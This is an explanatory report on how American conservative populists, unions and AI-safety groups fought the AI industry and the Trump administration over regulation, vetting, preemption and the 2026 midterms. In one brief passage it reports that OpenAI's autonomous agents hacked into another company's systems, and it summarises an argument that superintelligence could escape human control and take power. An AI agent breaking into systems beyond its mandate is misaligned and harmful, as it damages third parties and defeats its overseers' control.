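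According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coming in for a Landing* (2025), Ball argued in a session on technology and the family that nobody would go to the trouble of raising a child without believing that the future had something to offer. Michael Toscano, who directs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, shares that concern but reaches a different conclusion. He told Mitchell that the industry treats AI as fragile and in need of protection, when it is family life that is fragile.

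Ball said Grok lost the goodwill of social conservatives when xAI gave it what he called "hentai sex bots," a reference to a genre of Japanese animated pornography. Nguyen added that Musk's un-Christian ideas about raising the birth rate had not helped him. Nobody in her article gives figures on how many conservatives stopped using Grok, so Ball's claim is one well-placed adviser's impression.

On LessWrong, a commenter called dr_s doubted that the populists would stay angry if a major AI preached their own politics. If Ball is right, though, the Grok episode counts against that view. Grok was an attempt at an AI without the "woke" values that conservatives complain of, but it still offended them.

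### The religious objection

Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, a group that trains and supports conservatives in Washington, opened NatCon with an attack on transhumanism. She traced it to the serpent in Genesis, who promises Eve that "ye shall be as gods." She argued that every person has worth because God made humans in his image, and that people who set out to improve on human beings will start ranking them by quality and end up getting rid of those who fall short, such as children with Down syndrome. Hawley drew on the same belief to argue that no class of men may rule over the rest, because humans are "creatures—not gods" and there is only one God.

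Nguyen quoted Bovard's line that there is "no such thing as a transhuman conservative." The full speech, in The Federalist's *How To Stop MAGA From Getting Corrupted By Its Own Success* (2025), is friendlier to the industry than that line suggests. Bovard thanked the tech right for helping to elect Trump, said "AI research, yes," and told conservatives not to "cower in a Luddite crouch." She wanted AI engineers in the coalition as long as they did not run it. Much of what she condemned was genetic selection and enhancement, which building chatbots does not require.

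That gap is the strongest point in the American Conservative column. Its author regards transhumanism as a fringe enthusiasm of rich men trying to live longer, and suspects Hawley of using it to win support for policies he already wanted, as conservatives once used communism. Bannon, however, connects transhumanism with the AI industry. He said on War Room that the people building AI wanted eternal life as well as money and power, and he has called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit. Allen told Salon he thought Bannon meant the charge of blasphemy much more literally than Allen himself would.

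### Who decides

Closing the conference, Bannon granted that AI "could have tremendous upsides" but objected to the people in charge of it. He doubted their loyalty to the United States because some of them talked as if they belonged to a network rather than to any nation. He did not want such people deciding things for Americans, he said, and by Nguyen's account the audience applauded loudly. The Daily Signal's summary of the same speech doesn't mention AI, but reports that Bannon called for a complete economic break with China.

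Hawley likewise argued that AI, on its present course, strengthens people who are already the most powerful in the world. Some populists also fear surveillance. Bovard wanted protections so that defence contractors would not "blow away the Fourth Amendment," which limits government searches, and Chronicles quotes Bannon calling Palantir "really the villain." Sankar answers that AI cannot decide to oppress anyone, because people choose whether to build tools that protect civil liberties or erode them. That answer is compatible with Bannon's objection that very few people get to make the choice.

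The populists defend state sovereignty more out of this distrust than from any theory of federalism. Allen told Mitchell that states could "throw sand in the gears" of harmful AI and should do as much as possible to impede the companies. Mitchell also reported that Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had objected to Trump's December order, after Republicans were silent about it on its first day. But by January Blackburn, who had led the revolt against the moratorium, was promoting her own single federal rulebook. Voters do not strongly favour state oversight either. In a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 26 percent chose state governments, about as many as chose Congress or the industry itself.

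### The danger to the species

Only a few of the populists put human extinction first, as Miller did at NatCon. He explained that engineers train a modern AI system, a network with over a trillion internal connections, rather than writing it line by line, and that nobody knows how to read those connections or make sure that the system shares human interests. He put the chance that superintelligence would wipe out humanity at well over 50 percent, and said most safety experts put it at 20 percent or more, though he cited no survey. He said many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" when he raised the subject, so he spent most of his speech on what would happen if humanity survived.

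Allen told Salon about a similar range of opinion. He said some on the fringe, such as the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, take the idea of runaway AI "entirely too seriously," while many ordinary conservatives neither know nor care about it. Between these groups, he said, are many traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims who are apprehensive about AI for other reasons. Sankar thinks people who predict doom forget that humans control what AI does, but this doesn't answer Miller, who expects humans to lose that control.

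### China and the unions

The industry's best argument to conservatives is that China will build whatever America does not. Toscano responded at NatCon by asking why America should want to win. He summed up the government's message as a demand that Americans "part ways with everything" to beat China, even the hope that their children and grandchildren would live happier lives. His response is a good reason to consider what Americans would give up in the race, but it doesn't address what China would do with a lead.

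Miller said America and China were racing off a cliff, because a superintelligence would take power from whichever of them built it. He argued that once both governments understood this, both would stop, and neither would gain by cheating. His argument holds only if both governments believe a superintelligence would take power from them and each trusts the other to believe it. It also does not apply to weaker AI, where the leader may well gain something. The American Conservative columnist expected Beijing to carry on regardless, and Sankar warned that manufacturing productivity was growing by 6 percent a year in China, compared with 0.4 percent in America.

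Hawley and Bannon, by contrast, accept that the United States must beat China. They want to do it by keeping American chips from reaching China, which sets them against the chipmaker Nvidia and the administration that approved its sales there.

Toscano also proposed an alliance with labour unions, which Nguyen called a formerly heretical idea on the right. He said unions had long experience of confronting new technology, and that Trump might be remembered as "the man who saved the future" if he could bring them together with the right. The American Conservative columnist objected that the biggest unions represent teachers and government workers, support the left and favour immigration. Toscano had at least judged the unions correctly on AI. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that leaders of the AFL-CIO's 65 affiliated unions called for significant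 regulation at its convention in June 2026, although unions also see work for their members in building data centres.

### What Republican voters think

Nguyen wrote in December 2025 that few groups were more hostile to a ban on state AI laws than the MAGA base, but gave no figure. Tim Estes, whose company uses AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the groups opposed to the accelerationists made up "80% plus" of the base, though he cited no poll.

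Polls from 2026 show a good deal of worry about AI among Republicans, but less than among Democrats. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) asked 2,140 adults in late September whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. YouGov (2026) had asked a similar question around the start of June. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), from February and March, asked 519 Republicans and 646 Democrats how they expected AI to affect various parts of life over the next ten years.

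| Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% |
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 66% | 71% |
| Annenberg, February–March | Negative effect on film, music and other arts | 36% | 50% |
| Annenberg, February–March | Negative effect on how well government works | 22% | 37% |

The gap between the parties is 5 points in one poll and 22 in the other. AP-NORC's margin of error, 2.9 points for the whole sample and wider for each party, would not explain all of that difference. Trump may have changed some Republicans' views. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by September AI executives were calling for a slowdown and Trump was resisting it because of China. Neither poll tested this explanation.

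The populists are closest to Republican voters on work and human control of AI. In an AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats said the government should give high priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the same of economic growth and competition with China, the goals the tech right argues for.

Republican voters also have more faith than Bannon does in Washington's ability to regulate AI. In February, the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found Democrats more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, reversing the earlier pattern. All these figures cover Republicans in general, and Trump's most committed supporters may differ.

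Worry about AI does not mean that Republicans are ready to leave their party over it. Only about half of them told AP-NORC that their party would handle AI better, when they could also answer "neither" or "both equally." But when Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April to choose between the two parties, 84 percent of Republicans chose their own.

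## Alliances with the left and Republican AI politics in 2026

Republican voters showed little sign of leaving their party over AI, but the populists could still look for allies outside it. In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to see what the left and the right could agree on. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited them. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reported that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The group included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, activists who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, and MAGA media commentators.

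The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had signed its earlier set of principles, from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that leaving the companies out was "a very deliberate design choice," because their size and money let their views dominate other events. Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, said the US government, the only body that had been able to restrain the companies, now backed them.

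### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On March 4 the institute published the result, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), lists 33 principles under five themes. The principles would deny AI legal personhood, require labels telling people whether they are dealing with a bot, and make executives criminally liable for certain egregious harms.

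The document's signatories included Steve Bannon, American Federation of Teachers leader Randi Weingarten, former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Michael Toscano had called for an alliance with the unions at NatCon the previous September, and his Institute for Family Studies now appeared on the same list as Weingarten's union. Nguyen wrote that she had never seen a broader range of names on one political document. The institute had told her that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, was a signatory, but The Verge later corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

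Nguyen reported that 94 percent of the 90 people present approved even the least popular position. That is high for such a mixed group, but Tegmark had picked the guests, and people who thought AI needed no new restraint had little reason to come. The meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the guest list remains private. Everyone Nguyen quoted had organised the meeting, attended it or helped write the text. One of them, Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America, told her he foresaw no political opposition to the Declaration from either side.

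The institute then tested the principles on voters with the firm Tavern Research. Nguyen reported that support ranged from 69 percent for the principle on monopolies and concentrated control to 80 percent for the one on keeping humans in charge and protecting children, families and communities. Hardin gives 83 percent for human control and 77 percent for protecting children from emotional exploitation. Those two figures average 80, so Nguyen's figure may combine them, though neither writer explains the difference.

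A larger problem is that the sponsor was testing its own wording. "Humanity must remain in control of AI" is hard to disagree with and mentions no tradeoff. The general result is believable, because AP-NORC's independent poll in September also found the parties close on human control. But the institute's poll doesn't show how many voters would still want a rule if it slowed the economy or helped China.

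Weingarten saw the document as a way to put more pressure on lawmakers. Her union could lobby them on children's safety by itself, she told Nguyen, but they would be more nervous if churches, other unions and some of the lawmakers' own allies joined in. The institute supported this effort with an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, but as a charity it could not endorse candidates.

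Joe Allen, who had by then left his job at War Room, was wary of organising from above. "No one is going to engineer a pro-human movement," he told the group in New Orleans. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, was already attempting something close to that with Allen's help.

### Humans First

Nguyen's article mentions the new group, Humans First, only as the place where Allen was a senior fellow. Other outlets supply the group's history and most of the evidence on the White House's decisions and the elections that followed. The fullest account is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

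Allen said he began discussing the idea with the center's leaders, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, in the summer of 2025. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organisation in January 2026 with startup money lent by the center. The organisation launched in March with a left wing and a right wing, with Amy Kremer running the right wing. She had organised some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and later helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack.

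The arrangement lasted about a month. In April, Humans First became a conservative group with Kremer as its chair, and the left wing began to organize separately. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the two sides worked differently and used different words. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, left.

By then Humans First had critics on the right, who charged that effective altruists had built it and hired conservatives as a disguise. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers. Jordan Schachtel, a writer who also advises the pro-industry group Innovation Council Action, compared Humans First to a product in a new wrapper.

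The critics are largely right about the origins. Open Philanthropy, a foundation rooted in effective altruism, had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic, finances the foundation. People at the center also asked Brendan Steinhauser to suggest a leader for the conservative half, and he recommended Kremer. Steinhauser is a former Tea Party organiser who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI. Transformer disclosed that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder, which gave it a reason to be gentle, but it still published the facts that help the critics most.

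Kremer replied that she had not heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier, that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years, and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. The last point is only partly convincing, because the group still owed the center its loan in the summer and Kremer would not tell Transformer the amount.

None of this shows that the center or Moskovitz decides what Humans First does. Kremer had been mobilising conservatives against elites for seventeen years, and Allen, who says he never believed AI would destroy humanity, had been using the phrase "humans first" since May 2025. At a New Jersey protest in July, Transformer found more than 30 people of varied politics who had come because of a data centre. Hardly any of them knew much about Humans First beyond its name. Much of the anger the movement drew on predated it, though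 its money and staff came partly from people worried about AI risk.

On May 18 the group published a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser. Axios' *Scoop* quoted its central demand, for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous AI systems before release. The letter compared the most powerful systems to nuclear technology and aviation. The populists now wanted a federal regulator that could block releases, which went well beyond their position of the previous summer, when they had mainly wanted to stop Washington from taking away states' power to regulate AI.

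### Sacks leaves and the vetting order shrinks

David Sacks had stepped down as AI czar in late March, a few days after the White House published its outline for the federal law that Trump's December order had called for. The Verge's *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* argued that his pursuit of a blanket ban on state laws had alienated Republican governors and MAGA populists, and had made several other possible policy wins politically toxic. This is a fair account of the damage the campaign did him, but it does not show that the populists forced him out. He also kept his influence, as the events of May showed.

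That spring, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the administration. It was so good at hacking that the company restricted its release, fearing that criminals would use it against critical infrastructure. Officials spent weeks drafting an executive order in response. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that companies could have chosen to give their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI were in favour. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had even talked of licensing AI as the government licenses drugs, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, publicly rebuked him for it.

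Trump was due to sign the voluntary vetting plan on Thursday, May 21, but he called off the ceremony when technology executives were already travelling to it. Sacks had phoned him that day, and Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had made similar calls. Earlier in the week, Sacks had reportedly said he would not oppose the plan. According to Politico, as cited by Kahn, he now told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licence in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and he did not want to get in the way.

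This is better evidence of influence than anything Nguyen had for Bannon's effect on Marsha Blackburn, because the calls came just before the decision and Trump's stated reason resembles the callers' argument. It also shows that Musk could reach Trump by phone a year after their break.

The victory lasted twelve days, until Trump signed a revised order on June 2. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that senior aides had persuaded him that he could not put off a framework indefinitely. The revision cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and changed little else of substance. The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary scheme and told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin,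 Gass and colleagues, 2026).

UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* quotes a clause in the order saying that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement." The May letter had requested almost exactly such a requirement. The clause addresses Sacks's worry only for now, since a later president could replace the order.

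The populists could claim little credit for the vetting that survived. Officials had been negotiating for weeks before the letter appeared, and Mythos had prompted them to act. A Future of Life Institute poll, released the day after Trump's retreat, found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. The institute was again polling on an issue it campaigns on. Even if the true figures were much lower, Trump had given those voters voluntary testing and refused to let the government block dangerous models.

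### The September dispute

Events over the summer gave people who wanted restraint more arguments. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked into another company's systems in July, and that a former Anthropic employee warned in September that the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay on September 12 as calls for a slowdown grew.

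Trump responded by phone during the summit of *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, paused a live interview there to take the call. The audience cheered as Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax," according to Basu (2026) in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks went further and suggested that researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated."

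Transformer had reported signs over the summer that the accelerationists were losing influence, since Sacks had moved to an advisory role and another accelerationist, Sriram Krishnan, had left. But Basu reported that Sacks still had direct access to Trump and co-chaired the president's science council, where Zuckerberg, Marc Andreessen and another *All-In* host also had seats. A White House spokesman said the president listened to a variety of experts and that his openness to technology leaders had widened America's lead.

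The day after Trump's call, the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, which Sanders and Bannon both attended. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, found a real appetite for taking on the industry but no clear plan for doing it. The event fell short of a joint campaign. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told the audience that Congress should ban AI systems "too powerful for humans to control," and he and Sanders were preparing a bill against superintelligence. In his May letter, Bannon had called for the government to test such systems and decide which to approve. Both positions would restrain the companies, but a bill would have to choose between a ban and an approval process.

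*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before, but with no quick route to a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited Trump's opposition as an obstacle to consensus. Basu reported that people inside the AI companies feared warnings about catastrophe would come to sound like opposition to Trump. This would hurt the populists most, because Kremer's whole argument to Republicans is that a loyal Trump supporter can want AI regulated.

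### The midterm elections

The industry went into the November elections with far more money than its opponents. Sacks had endorsed an operation of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules. The backers of a separate political committee, Leading the Future, include Andreessen's investment firm. That committee had already spent millions against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who championed state AI rules, and he lost his bid for Congress.

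Democrats nevertheless won control of both the House and the Senate. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, called the result an "overwhelming voter mandate" for regulating technology. Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, and Annie Andrews, elected senator in South Carolina, had both campaigned for a moratorium on data centres. Voters in many places also passed measures to curb data centres. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, made the broader claim that AI was a main force behind the economic disruption and political corruption that drove people to vote.

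Most of this shows that candidates could run against AI and win, not that they won because of it. Marwick's own list of the election's main issues includes the cost of living, Trump's unpopularity, tariffs and the war on Iran. In a year like that, many Democrats would have won whatever they thought about data centres. Comparing these candidates with similar Democrats who left AI out of their campaigns would help show whether the issue mattered, but Marwick does not do this.

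The ballot measures are stronger evidence, because people were voting on data centres directly. But someone might vote against a data centre to keep electricity bills down and have no opinion on chatbots or superintelligence. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) says that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. A Verge report from the spring, as summarised in MF Strategies' *The Impact*, similarly found that most Americans wanted the government to regulate AI but that the issue was not changing their votes.

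According to Curi (2026), in *MAGA figures hope Jensen Huang's spy scandal finally breaks Trump's embrace*, the populists took the result as proof that people across the political spectrum disliked AI. But it was also awkward for them, because their own party lost both chambers of Congress, where Republican votes had given them their one clear victory.

### Huang's resignation

Nine days after the election, Huang resigned from Nvidia amid revelations about an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, giving the populists another opening. Bannon, who said he had called Huang an agent of Chinese influence "a thousand times," told Curi that America should cut off all chip sales to China. Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, had warned about Nvidia for more than a year. He argued that Trump had always seen China as a commercial rival with whom he could strike a better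 deal, and that the allegations were the strongest evidence yet that China was an adversary.

Trump did not draw that conclusion. He backed away from a suggestion that Huang might join a trip to China, but he also called him a "Legend" who had done "a fantastic job." Huang's supporters soon lobbied the White House to help him get his job back. The scandal strengthened the case for limiting chip exports, which was already gaining support in Congress. It had much less bearing on whether the government should test AI models or let states regulate them, and a president could easily tighten export limits while leaving oversight of the models to the industry.

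### Preemption at the end of the year

Congress had still not overridden state AI laws by the end of November, but the administration had kept trying to do so without Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

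Colorado had already replaced its law against AI discrimination in May with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI had both sued over the original law, but no court had yet ruled. The timing fits Charlie Bullock's prediction that federal pressure would discourage state legislators, though it does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change.

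The leading bill in the House comes from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Their first draft would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The version they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, is narrow. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. States could still protect minors and set rules for businesses that use AI.

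On November 19, with Democrats about to take over the House, Trahan called for "floor preemption," which Nguyen compared to the minimum wage. It would give the populists most of what they wanted for the states, but someone, probably a judge, would have to decide which of two AI laws protects people more.
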